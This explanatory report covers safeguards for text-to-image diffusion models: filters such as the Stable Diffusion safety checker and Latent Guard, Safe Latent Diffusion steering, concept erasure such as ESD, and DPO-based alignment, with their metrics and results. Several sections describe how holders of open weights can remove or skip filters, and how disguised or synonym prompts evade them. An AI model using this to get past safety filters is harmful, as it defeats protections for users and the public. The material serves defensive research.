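# Removing harmful concepts from text-to-image models: filters, concept erasure and safety alignment, and how many concepts each can remove

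## How text-to-image models work and where harmful images can be stopped

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. It learns from very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, and learns to draw whatever they contain, including bicycles, the styles of living painters, nudity, wounds and hateful symbols. In this report, a concept is anything nameable that a model can draw and a safeguard may target, such as an object, a person, an artist's style or a kind of violence.

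Much of the research on removing concepts uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models with open weights, which means anyone can download, run and change them. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a web-scraped dataset, and its developers did not remove the images that the dataset's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured the consequences by using Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate ten images from each of 4,703 prompts written by real users, a test set they named I2P. Automatic detectors flagged 39 per cent of the images as inappropriate. But a toxicity scorer rated only 1.5 per cent of the prompts as toxic, so a list of forbidden words would have caught very little.

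### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, guided by a prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced its underlying design, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image rather than from the pixels, so each step takes much less computation. The system has three parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and can turn a latent back into a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its words. A denoising network removes noise from the latent, guided by the text embeddings.

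Training starts from a captioned picture. The autoencoder compresses it, and the training program adds random noise ε to the latent, a little or a lot depending on a randomly chosen step number t. The network receives the noisy latent z_t, the step number and the embedded caption, and has to predict the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

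Here c stands for the text embeddings of the caption, ε_θ for the network with weights θ, and 𝔼 for the average over pictures, noise and steps. This loss doesn't distinguish acceptable pictures from harmful ones, so the network gets better at drawing whatever the training set shows.

To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the software subtracts a small part of it, and these two steps repeat, usually around 50 times. The autoencoder then decodes the finished latent into an image.

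The prompt steers each of these steps through cross-attention layers. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, give a plain account of them, because their own erasure method rewrites part of these layers. Each layer multiplies a text embedding c by two weight matrices, which yields a key, k = W_k c, and a value, v = W_v c. From every region of the half-finished image the layer also computes a query. It compares queries with keys and mixes the values accordingly:

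$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The softmax turns the match scores into shares that add up to one, and scaling by d, the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. A region whose query matches the key for "bicycle" receives mostly the value for "bicycle". A word's key therefore determines which regions it affects, and its value determines what it adds to them. Changing W_k and W_v so that a painter's name produces the keys and values of the word "art" makes the rest of the network draw generic art in response to that name.

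One more device strengthens the grip of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without conditioning by dropping the label at random during training. At each denoising step the software then asks for two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr)$$

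Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, with s = 1 + w. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the model uses its ordinary conditional prediction, and above 1 it overshoots that prediction. If one entry of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series adopted the technique, according to the overview *Generative Models* (2026).

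### Five places to intervene

A developer can try to stop harmful images by acting on the training data, the prompt, the denoising steps, the weights or the finished image. On a hosted service, the company runs all of these safeguards and users have no access to them. Someone who has the weights can run the model themselves, so the company no longer controls all of the safeguards.

**Training data.** If harmful images are left out of the training set, users have no safeguard to switch off, although further training can teach the model the missing content. Changing what is excluded requires training the model again. The filtering can also be incomplete. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered sexual material from the denoising network's training data but not from the text encoder's, and Schramowski and colleagues still found that the model linked some nationalities with nudity.

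Commercial services check prompts against lists of banned words or use a language model to screen them for harmful intent. This check is a separate program that runs before the image model, so someone with the model's weights can skip it and feed a prompt straight to the text encoder.

**Denoising steps.** Safe Latent Diffusion, the method of Schramowski and colleagues, turns classifier-free guidance against unwanted content. A developer writes down a short text S naming what the model should avoid; theirs has 20 entries, among them hate, violence, nudity and weapons. At each step the network makes a third noise prediction, for S, and the software subtracts a correction γ that points towards it:

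$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\bigr)$$

In this formula, c_p is the user's prompt and s_g is the ordinary guidance scale. The correction applies only to entries where the prediction for the prompt minus the prediction for S is below a threshold, so much of the picture can stay the same. In all but the strongest setting, it also starts only after some warm-up steps, so the composition can form first. The share of flagged images on I2P fell from 39 per cent to 29 per cent in the weakest of four settings and to 9 per cent in the strongest.

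The method needs a model that has already learned the concepts to be avoided, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all harmful material from the training data. In their own experiment, though, steering worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. The steering happens in the software that runs the denoising loop and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the ordinary loop bypasses it.

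A developer can change the model's weights, so that the download contains no separate safety part to disable. A user can then restore the removed concepts only by retraining the model or using an unedited copy. The original Stable Diffusion weights are already public, and releasing an edited version does not remove those copies.

Many methods make the change with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models. Training leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

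$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 entries, a rank-4 addition BA has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. A developer can keep BA as a separate file or merge it into the weights, after which it adds no computation when the model runs. A user can decline to load a separate file, and anyone who knows BA can subtract it from the merged weights. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends publishing only the merged weights, which makes the safeguard hard to reverse without retraining.

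**Finished image.** Stable Diffusion's software includes a safety checker, a classifier that checks each image after generation and withholds those it classifies as unsafe. The checker is separate from the image model, and anyone with the weights can delete it from the program. Schramowski and colleagues found in 2022 that a public image site was producing images the checker would have withheld.

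### Filters, concept erasure and safety alignment

Filters are checks outside the image-making network. They block a prompt or a finished picture and leave the model's abilities as they were.

Concept erasure changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer draws a named concept. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe the common approach, which is to choose a harmless stand-in, such as "artist" for "Van Gogh", and alter the model until it responds to the erased name as it used to respond to the stand-in. Fine-tuning methods do this gradually, by training the model until its noise predictions for the erased name match its original predictions for the stand-in. Closed-form methods calculate new cross-attention matrices from a formula, which takes much less time.

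Safety alignment also changes the weights, but it uses examples rather than the name of a concept. AlignGuard uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs with one marked as better. Each pair consists of an unsafe image and a safe one with similar content, and training makes the safe image more likely even when the prompt describes the unsafe one. When a user requests a violent scene, the aligned model generates a harmless one without additional computation or a separate component to inspect the prompt or image. Alignment is sometimes called filtering, perhaps because the user's experience is much the same.

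Safe Latent Diffusion doesn't fit neatly into any of the three definitions. Kim and Qi count it as concept erasure applied when the model is used, and Liu and colleagues also list it under concept removal. But for someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, it belongs with the filters, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

### Measuring what is gone and what is left

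Inappropriate probability (IP) is the share of generated images that automatic detectors flag as unsafe, so lower is safer. Schramowski and colleagues counted an image as inappropriate if either of two detectors flagged it: Q16, which looks for many kinds of inappropriate content, or NudeNet, which looks for exposed genitalia. The detectors raise some false alarms, and Liu and colleagues measured an IP of 0.06 on harmless captions.

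Three other measures assess how well the rest of the model still works. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network converts each image to a list of features, and FID is the distance between the feature statistics of the two sets. A lower FID is better, but scores are comparable only within the same test set-up. For example, unedited Stable Diffusion has an FID of 14.49 in the tests of Gandikota and colleagues, who used about 30,000 captions, and 69.77 in those of Liu and colleagues, who used 3,000.

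CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images to give matching pictures and texts similar embeddings (vectors). *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) defines the score as 2.5 times the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings, with negative values set to zero. Papers on concept removal use a different scale, which appears to be the cosine similarity multiplied by 100. On that scale, a Stable Diffusion model that is working normally scores about 31 to 35.

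LPIPS measures how different two pictures look. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced it and showed that the internal features of image-recognition networks track human judgements of similarity. As *AEROBLADE* (2024) explains, LPIPS runs both pictures through such a network, compares the activations at several layers, averages the differences over the image area and adds up the results. Two identical pictures score zero. Researchers on erasure compare images made before and after an edit from the same prompt and the same starting noise, where a low score is good because it means the edit changed the image little. Liu and colleagues apply LPIPS to pairs of outputs to check that a model still produces varied pictures, so a fall in the score would mean that variety had been lost.

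A hypothetical example shows why IP should be reported with other measures. Suppose a model produces 400 flagged images from 1,000 unsafe prompts, an IP of 0.40. One edit lowers IP to 0.08 and another lowers it to 0.01. The second edit has the much better IP, but it also raises FID from 15 to 240 and lowers CLIPScore from 31 to 4, because the model now produces grey speckle for every prompt, including "a red bicycle against a wall". The detectors find no nudity in the speckle, so IP is low even though the edit has removed harmless concepts along with the harmful ones.

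Something close to this happened when Liu and colleagues used the method of Gandikota and colleagues to erase 723 concepts at once. IP on their own test prompts dropped from 0.51 to 0.02, but FID rose to 245.36 and CLIPScore fell from 33.52 to 3.06.

### How many concepts has a method removed?

The number of concepts a method can remove may refer to the names on the list it was given, the concepts its training examples covered, or the concepts that tests have shown to be gone while the rest of the model still works. These counts can differ widely. Gandikota and colleagues ran their edit on lists of up to 1,000 artists. With 100 names, CLIPScore was 30.08, compared with 31.32 for the unedited model, and FID barely changed. CLIPScore fell to 21.06 with 500 names and 16.79 with 1,000. The edit therefore accepts 1,000 names, but the model still works well only up to about 100. These scores measure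 only the effect on the rest of the model, so each of the 100 styles must be tested separately to confirm that it is gone.

Concepts also differ in breadth. "Violence" counts as one concept but covers many possible pictures, while the name of a minor illustrator covers few. A method that handles seven broad categories therefore doesn't necessarily do less than one that handles a hundred painters.

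AlignGuard's figure of 723 is the number of concepts in its training examples. Liu and colleagues say it removes seven times more harmful concepts than earlier methods, but they report IP only for whole test sets and for seven categories, so their results don't show whether any particular concept has been removed. Some of the 723, such as "knife", are not meant to disappear. Liu and colleagues want the model to keep drawing kitchens with knives but refuse scenes of someone using a knife as a threat. The method may also work on more than the 723 concepts, because alignment reduced IP in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.41 to 0.06 on prompts built from 200 concepts outside the training set.

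## Filters on prompts and images: the Stable Diffusion safety checker and Latent Guard

The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion has a list of only 20 concepts, which covers little beyond sexual content. Filters that read the prompt can work from lists of hundreds or thousands of concepts, and a longer list doesn't make the pictures worse, because these filters don't change the image model. They can miss harmful prompts worded in ways the list doesn't cover, and they can block prompts for scenes where a listed thing is harmless.

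### The safety checker in Stable Diffusion

The safety checker works on the finished image. According to the model card for version 1.4, reproduced in DeepInfra's *stable diffusion v1 4*, it compares each image with a hard-coded list of unsafe concepts. The developers hide the names of the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The code is public, but it stores the concepts as CLIP embeddings, so readers see numbers rather than names. The copy in Hugging Face's *safety checker* has room for 17 concepts and three more labelled "special care".

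For each picture, the program computes an embedding e with CLIP's image encoder and measures its cosine similarity to every concept embedding c_i. Each concept has its own threshold τ_i, and the program calculates a score:

$$s_i = \cos(e, c_i) - \tau_i + a$$

If the score for any of the 17 concepts is above zero, the user gets a black image and a suggestion to try another prompt or random seed. The three special-care concepts never black out an image on their own. A match with one of them raises a from 0 to 0.01, which makes the other 17 thresholds slightly easier to cross. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.215 to a concept whose threshold is 0.220 scores −0.005 and passes. If it also matches a special-care concept, its score rises to 0.005 and the program withholds it.

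A comment in the code warns that a higher value of *a* makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless images. Boykis (2022), who examined this code, observed that the thresholds ultimately rest on human judgement. Outsiders have little information with which to check that judgement. *DiffGuard* (2024) notes that the developers published the 17 vectors without identifying the concepts they represent, and CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists the developer, languages and licence as "More information needed".

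Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested the checker and seven other image classifiers in *UnsafeBench*. They collected about 10,000 images, some from the web and some from a gallery of AI-generated pictures, and labelled them by hand as safe or unsafe in 11 categories. The labels are uncertain because the annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47). The safety checker covers only one of the 11 categories, sexual content, and leaves out the others, such as hate, violence and self-harm.

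Within that one category, the checker had an F1 score of 0.833 on real photographs and other web images but only 0.727 on AI-generated images, the only kind it checks in use. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe images that are flagged. Qu and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately for this filter, but if both were 0.727, it would miss 27 per cent of sexual images, and 27 per cent of its alarms would be false. They also examined the mistakes of the checker and two similar classifiers, and found that nudity in a painted or drawn style often passed as safe, as did grids of several small pictures.

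Newer classifiers cover more categories but still make many errors. Q16, one of the two detectors behind the inappropriate probability, missed 31 per cent of hateful images and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the safe images in that category. GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that reads both images and text, missed 14 per cent but wrongly flagged 43 per cent of the safe ones. It was the best classifier overall, with an F1 of 0.709. Checking 1,000 images with it took about 50 minutes and cost about $20.

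### Latent Guard: a list of meanings

Checking the prompt first avoids wasting computation on an image that the service would then withhold. The simplest filter searches the prompt for words on a forbidden list, which takes almost no computation but fails when the user picks another word. A language model can judge the meaning of the whole prompt, but it needs far more computation. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) proposed an intermediate filter that keeps the list but compares meanings instead of spellings.

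Latent Guard starts from the text encoder that the image model already uses. It leaves this encoder frozen and adds a small trained layer with 1.3 million parameters. The layer contains the same cross-attention mechanism as Stable Diffusion, but here a concept c from the list supplies the query and the prompt p supplies the keys and values. It uses 16 sets of queries, keys and values side by side and merges their results. Words in the prompt that relate to the concept receive most of the weight and the others fade, so the filter obtains a different summary vector h_p of the prompt for every concept on the list. Another part of the layer converts the concept itself into a vector h_c. The filter blocks the prompt if, for at least one listed concept,

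$$D_{\cos}(h_c, h_p) < \gamma$$

D_cos is the cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and γ is a threshold that the operator sets.

Training teaches the layer to place a concept close to the prompts that contain it. Each training example consists of a concept, an unsafe prompt built around it and a harmless prompt about the same subject. For the concept of murder, the unsafe prompt might describe someone murdering a man, and the harmless prompt might describe someone kissing the same man. Training moves the concept closer to the unsafe prompt and further from the harmless prompt and all other prompts in the batch. The process takes about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

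Without the harmless counterparts, the filter distinguished unsafe prompts from harmless ones much less reliably. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one (0.5 would be guessing). On prompts that used a synonym for the listed concept, the AUC was 0.914 with the harmless counterparts and 0.607 without them.

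The layer learns how concepts relate to prompts in general, so it also works for concepts that weren't in its training data. An operator adds a concept by running its name through the encoder and the layer once and storing the resulting vector. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about one millisecond, and checking it against 3,000 takes at most about 35 milliseconds. Stable Diffusion takes seconds to generate an image.

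No existing dataset paired harmful concepts with prompts, so the team had a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, write one, called CoPro. The model listed harmful concepts, wrote captions of up to 20 words that contained the exact term for each concept, and then rephrased each caption to remove the harmful content. CoPro covers 723 concepts, of which 578 are used for both training and testing and 145 only for testing. AlignGuard's training set, CoProV2, has the same number of concepts because it builds on CoPro. CoPro has 56,526 unsafe prompts and 226,104 prompts in total, because each unsafe prompt also has a harmless version, a version with a synonym and a version disguised to evade filters.

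### Listed and unlisted concepts

The table shows the share of CoPro test prompts that three filters correctly classified as safe or unsafe. "New concepts" are the 145 concepts absent from Latent Guard's training data. During the test, these concepts were on both Latent Guard's list and the word list.

| Filter | Training concepts, exact term | Training concepts, synonym | New concepts, exact term | New concepts, synonym |
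|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.895 | 0.482 |
| Language model (7 billion parameters) | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.746 | 0.757 |
| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.867 | 0.824 |

Half of the prompts in each test are harmless, so a filter that let everything through would score 0.5. The word list scored about the same on synonyms. It had the best score when the prompt contained the exact term for a new concept, so Liu, Khakzar and colleagues recommend running a word list before Latent Guard. Latent Guard was correct on more than 80 per cent of the disguised prompts.

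These accuracies imply many errors. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, an accuracy of 0.868 means the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 26 per cent. For synonyms they add up to 34 per cent. The published results don't give the two rates separately, and an operator can trade one for the other by changing γ.

To test unlisted concepts, the team removed entries from the list at random. With 10 per cent of the list left, accuracy on the training concepts fell from 0.868 to 0.810 for exact terms and from 0.828 to 0.772 for synonyms. On the new concepts it fell much further, from 0.867 to 0.620 for exact terms and from 0.824 to 0.615 for synonyms. Latent Guard thus retains some ability to recognise an unlisted concept if its training data included similar prompts, but otherwise it is not much better than chance.

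Prompts from outside CoPro are harder too. On a test that combined the I2P prompts with harmless captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, Latent Guard's AUC was 0.749, compared with 0.985 on the exact terms in CoPro. Its accuracy was 0.701, even though the team had tuned the threshold for each dataset, and the word list scored 0.485. On Unsafe Diffusion, another collection of prompts, halving Latent Guard's concept list reduced its accuracy from 0.794 to 0.600. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge that results depend heavily on the concept list and that no list can include every concept.

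Latent Guard's results are more favourable when measured on the generated images. On I2P, it reduced Stable Diffusion 1.5's inappropriate probability from 0.365 to 0.066. A version of the model from which other researchers had erased sexual content scored 0.312. This comparison favours the filter for two reasons. The detectors look for many kinds of harm, but the erasure had targeted only sexual content. The team also counted every blocked prompt as a blank image, so a filter that blocked all prompts would have had a perfect score.

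Text filters can therefore handle more than a few concepts. Latent Guard recognised 145 concepts that it had not trained on nearly as well as the 578 that it had, and lengthening its list further adds almost no time. The tests also show that its performance depends heavily on the list containing the right entries.

### Context and false alarms

A prompt about a knife in a kitchen and one about a knife in an assault both contain the concept "knife", and Latent Guard has little basis for distinguishing them. Its training dataset, CoPro, labels a prompt unsafe if it was written around a listed concept, even when the scene is harmless. For example, one of the sample captions for "gun" in the instructions to Mixtral describes a detective touching his own weapon. The dataset's harmless counterparts don't correct this, because Mixtral had to remove the concept from them completely. An operator can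 list "knife" and block pictures of people cooking with one, or leave it off and rely on a narrower entry such as "stabbing" to catch the assault.

A prompt classed as unsafe may not produce an unsafe image. Q16 and NudeNet flagged only 23 per cent of the images the team generated from CoPro's unsafe test prompts. The detectors probably missed some unsafe images, but some of the prompts must have produced acceptable ones.

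Several later guards try to judge the prompt as a whole. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) do without the list of concepts. They noticed that Stable Diffusion's text encoder gathers a prompt's meaning in the embedding of a marker that it places at the end. A small three-layer network uses only this embedding to give the prompt a safety score between 0 and 1. Its data consisted of 9,275 harmless prompts and 10,585 unsafe ones from seven categories. The harmless prompts included some that could look unsafe, such as those about bridesmaids' dresses in "nude" tones and a medical exercise on gunshot wounds.

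A prompt with a safety score above 0.5 goes straight to the image model. For any other prompt, SafeGuider searches for words to remove. It first tests how dropping each word changes the score, then tries combinations, keeping up to six candidates at every step. It looks for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 and an embedding whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.5. The user then receives an image generated from the remaining words instead of a refusal.

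On prompts written to get past filters, Qi and colleagues report miss rates of at most 5.48 per cent for SafeGuider and between 2.06 and 99.16 per cent for commercial moderation services. They also report that SafeGuider produced an image for 100 per cent of harmless prompts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because SafeGuider produces an image whether or not it classifies a prompt as harmful, and it may have removed words from some of the harmless prompts.

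VALOR, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, presented at a 2026 conference, handles context more explicitly. It begins with a word list and then compares the prompt with a set of unsafe phrases by cosine similarity, much as Latent Guard does but without training a new layer. A third check looks for combinations. It has one set of sensitive places, such as a parliament, and one set of acts that would be out of place there, and it flags a prompt only if the similarity to both sets is above a threshold:

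$$\max_{l \in L}\cos(f(p), f(l)) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{a \in A}\cos(f(p), f(a)) > \tau$$

Here f is the sentence encoder, L is the set of places and A is the set of acts. The same rule could distinguish the two knives if someone wrote a set of threatening actions to go with a set of weapons. But someone has to think of each pair of sets in advance, so the rule can still miss harmful combinations that nobody anticipated.

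VALOR's last check on the prompt looks for negation. Image models handle negation poorly, and a prompt that says an act is forbidden often produces a picture of that act. VALOR parses the prompt's grammar to find words such as "banned" or "not" attached to something unsafe. When any of the four checks finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt, following instructions that depend on the kind of problem. A classifier inspects the resulting image, and if it is still unsafe, VALOR adds a request for a respectful illustration style and generates the image again.

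Zhao and colleagues built one test set for combinations and another for negation and similar ambiguities. They ran VALOR with four language models and four image models. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results across the four image models.

| Language model | Combinations: misses | Combinations: false alarms | Ambiguity: misses | Ambiguity: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 5.5–11.0% | 0% | 0–3.9% | 0–2.0% |
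| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 18.7–19.8% | 0% | 31.0–33.3% | 0–0.3% |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | 6.6% | 5.9–8.0% | 0–0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0–4.4% | 1.6–4.9% | 0–2.0% | 0–0.9% |

Most of these rates are low, though the team wrote both the tests and the rules. The results are also not fully consistent. For DeepSeek with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the main results show no false alarms on combinations, but a later experiment with apparently the same set-up shows a rate of 6.5 per cent.

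Even a small false-alarm rate matters when nearly all prompts are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are unsafe and that a filter performs as VALOR did with Zephyr on combinations, with no misses and 6.6 per cent false alarms. It flags all 100 unsafe prompts and 653 harmless ones, so almost seven in eight alarms are false. Everyday prompts are probably easier to judge than the difficult cases in this test set. Still, the example shows the appeal of rewriting flagged prompts, since a user whose harmless prompt is flagged gets a slightly different picture, which is less of a nuisance than a refusal.

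VALOR also supports the claim that filters don't degrade the image model. On ordinary captions, its CLIPScore was 24.65, the same as that of unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three of the four erasure methods in the same comparison scored lower, between 22.28 and 23.41. However, VALOR's language model adds between about 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt.

*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) takes context into account in another way. Like Latent Guard, it trains a small network on top of frozen CLIP embeddings, but it compares the prompt with whole sets of harmful and benign concepts, while Latent Guard compares it with one concept at a time. In principle, this lets the harmless parts of a prompt count in its favour, so vegetables and a chopping board could outweigh the knife.

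### Layers in hosted services

Companies that run image models on their own servers can combine all of these checks, but there is little public information about how they do so. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues found signs that Midjourney and Leonardo.ai use word lists. For DALL-E 3, they describe a combination of word lists, a language model that processes the prompt and a classifier for the finished image, citing OpenAI's 2023 system card. This information doesn't include miss rates or false-alarm rates for any service as a whole. Qi and colleagues' figures for commercial moderation cover separate text-checking products, including ones from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, rather than complete image services.

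Liu, Khakzar and colleagues suggest four layers for such a service: a word list, Latent Guard, Safe Latent Diffusion during denoising and a classifier on the finished image. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on different requests. If two filters each miss 20 per cent of unsafe requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent get past both. If they tend to miss the same requests, the second filter adds much less. In tests by Qu and colleagues, 58 hateful images got past both Q16 and GPT-4V. Adding filters also increases false alarms. Two filters that each stop 5 per cent of harmless requests together stop nearly 10 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated.

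If a request gets past all the filters, the unchanged image model draws the harmful picture as well as it ever could.

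## Erased Stable Diffusion: fine-tuning a model against one concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the model's weights to build in the kind of steering used in Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). ESD works fairly well on a single concept, but erasing 14 concepts one after another left a model that could hardly draw anything.

### Steering during denoising

Schramowski and colleagues calculate SLD's correction γ from the model's noise prediction for the unsafe text, c_S, and its prediction without any text:

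$$\gamma = \mu\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr)$$

The multiplier μ differs from entry to entry. It is zero where the prediction for the user's prompt exceeds the prediction for the unsafe text by more than a threshold λ. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to 1.

In the earlier guidance example, one entry was 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with one, and guidance raised it to 2.45. If the prediction for the unsafe text is 0.49, the prompt and the unsafe text push the entry in nearly the same direction. In the second-strongest setting, μ reaches its cap, γ is 0.29 and the result drops to 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.01 = 0.275. If the prediction for the unsafe text is 0.1, the gap between 0.1 and 0.5 is well above the threshold, so the entry stays at 2.45.

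SLD also adds a momentum term, a running average of earlier corrections, which strengthens the correction where it keeps pointing in the same direction. The momentum builds up during the warm-up steps, before SLD applies any correction. The four settings differ in warm-up, threshold, scale and momentum. For prompts that would have produced nudity, the medium setting tended to produce a bikini, and the stronger ones added more clothing, such as a dress.

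The 9 per cent of I2P images still flagged in the strongest setting is close to the detectors' false-alarm rate, so many of those images may have been harmless. The effect on the quality of other images is less certain. Schramowski and colleagues measured a rise in FID from 14.43 to 18.76 in the strongest setting, but people who compared pairs of images rated the SLD image as equal or better in quality about 63 per cent of the time. The developers of ESD repeated the FID measurement and got 25.29.

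The negative prompt is a simpler technique that works about as well as SLD's medium setting, leaving 18 per cent of images flagged compared with 19 per cent. It uses the prediction for the unwanted text in place of the prediction without text, so guidance moves away from the unwanted text everywhere. However, it changes the picture more than SLD does and gives the developer less control.

### Training the steering into the weights

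Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted an edit that would remain in place after a developer published the weights. ESD needs only the name of the concept and no training images. It starts from a statement of which images should become less likely:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here θ* stands for the original weights and θ for the edited ones. P_θ*(x) is the probability that the original model produces image x, and P_θ*(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept c. Dividing by the second probability makes an image less likely the more clearly it shows the concept, and the exponent η sets the strength of this effect.

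Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly, but a diffusion model's noise predictions approximate the gradient of their logarithm, up to a scaling factor. Bayes' rule replaces P(c | x) with P(x | c)P(c)/P(x). Taking logarithms and gradients then gives a noise prediction that the edited model should copy:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\bigr)$$

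This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. The bracketed term is the change that the concept's name makes to the prediction, and the target subtracts η times that change from the prediction made without the name.

Training uses two copies of the denoising network. One keeps the original weights and stays frozen, while the other changes. In each round, the trainable copy partly denoises an image in response to the concept's name. The frozen copy then makes two noise predictions for this half-finished image, one with the name and one without, and the training program combines them into the target. The loss is the squared difference between the target and the trainable copy's own prediction:

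$$L = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

The frozen copy keeps the target stable. If the program calculated the target from the network being trained, the direction to move away from would fade as the network's representation of the concept weakened.

With the earlier numbers and η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Once the network has learned to predict −0.1 for the concept's name, ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05, instead of the original model's 2.45. The user's software hasn't changed, but it now pushes the image away from the concept. Gandikota and colleagues trained each model for 1,000 steps with one example per step. By comparison, they say that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours.

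The effect depends on which layers the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which take in the prompt, so it acts mainly when the prompt mentions the concept. This suits erasing artists' names, because a model can lose "Van Gogh" while other painters' styles stay mostly intact. ESD-u changes all the other layers and weakens the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for erasing nudity, since many prompts that produce nude images contain no sexual words.

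However, even ESD-x affects prompts that don't use the erased words. In one test, ESD-x erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", each from a separate model. When prompted for the tower by name, the original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average.

### The original results

On the I2P prompts, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 134 after ESD-u had erased "nudity", a fall of 83 per cent. It flagged 417 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. On everyday captions, ESD-u at η = 1 had an FID of 13.68, slightly better than the unedited model's 14.50.

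Raising η removed slightly more nudity but did much more damage to other images. At η = 1, nudity fell by 83 per cent, and accuracy on pictures of ten kinds of object, as judged by an image classifier, fell by 7 per cent. At η = 10, nudity fell by 92 per cent and accuracy on objects by 34 per cent.

In a test of artistic styles, 13 participants looked at five real works by an artist or from a comic series and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a sixth picture had the same source. Imitations by the unedited model averaged 3.21, slightly more than the 3.16 for real works by similar artists. After ESD-x had erased the style, the average was 1.12, compared with 2.00 for SLD and 2.22 for a negative prompt. When ESD-x had erased a different style, imitations averaged 2.92, so erasing one style slightly weakened imitations of others. SLD and the negative prompt weakened them more, with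 averages of 2.50 and 2.44.

Objects were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to make ten models, each with one object erased, and checked their images with a classifier. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6 per cent of images, down from 78.2 per cent. Recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. The results varied widely by object. Erasing "French horn" removed almost every horn but reduced recognition of the other objects from 75.8 to 49.4 per cent. Erasing "church" mostly just removed crosses, so the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2 per cent of images.

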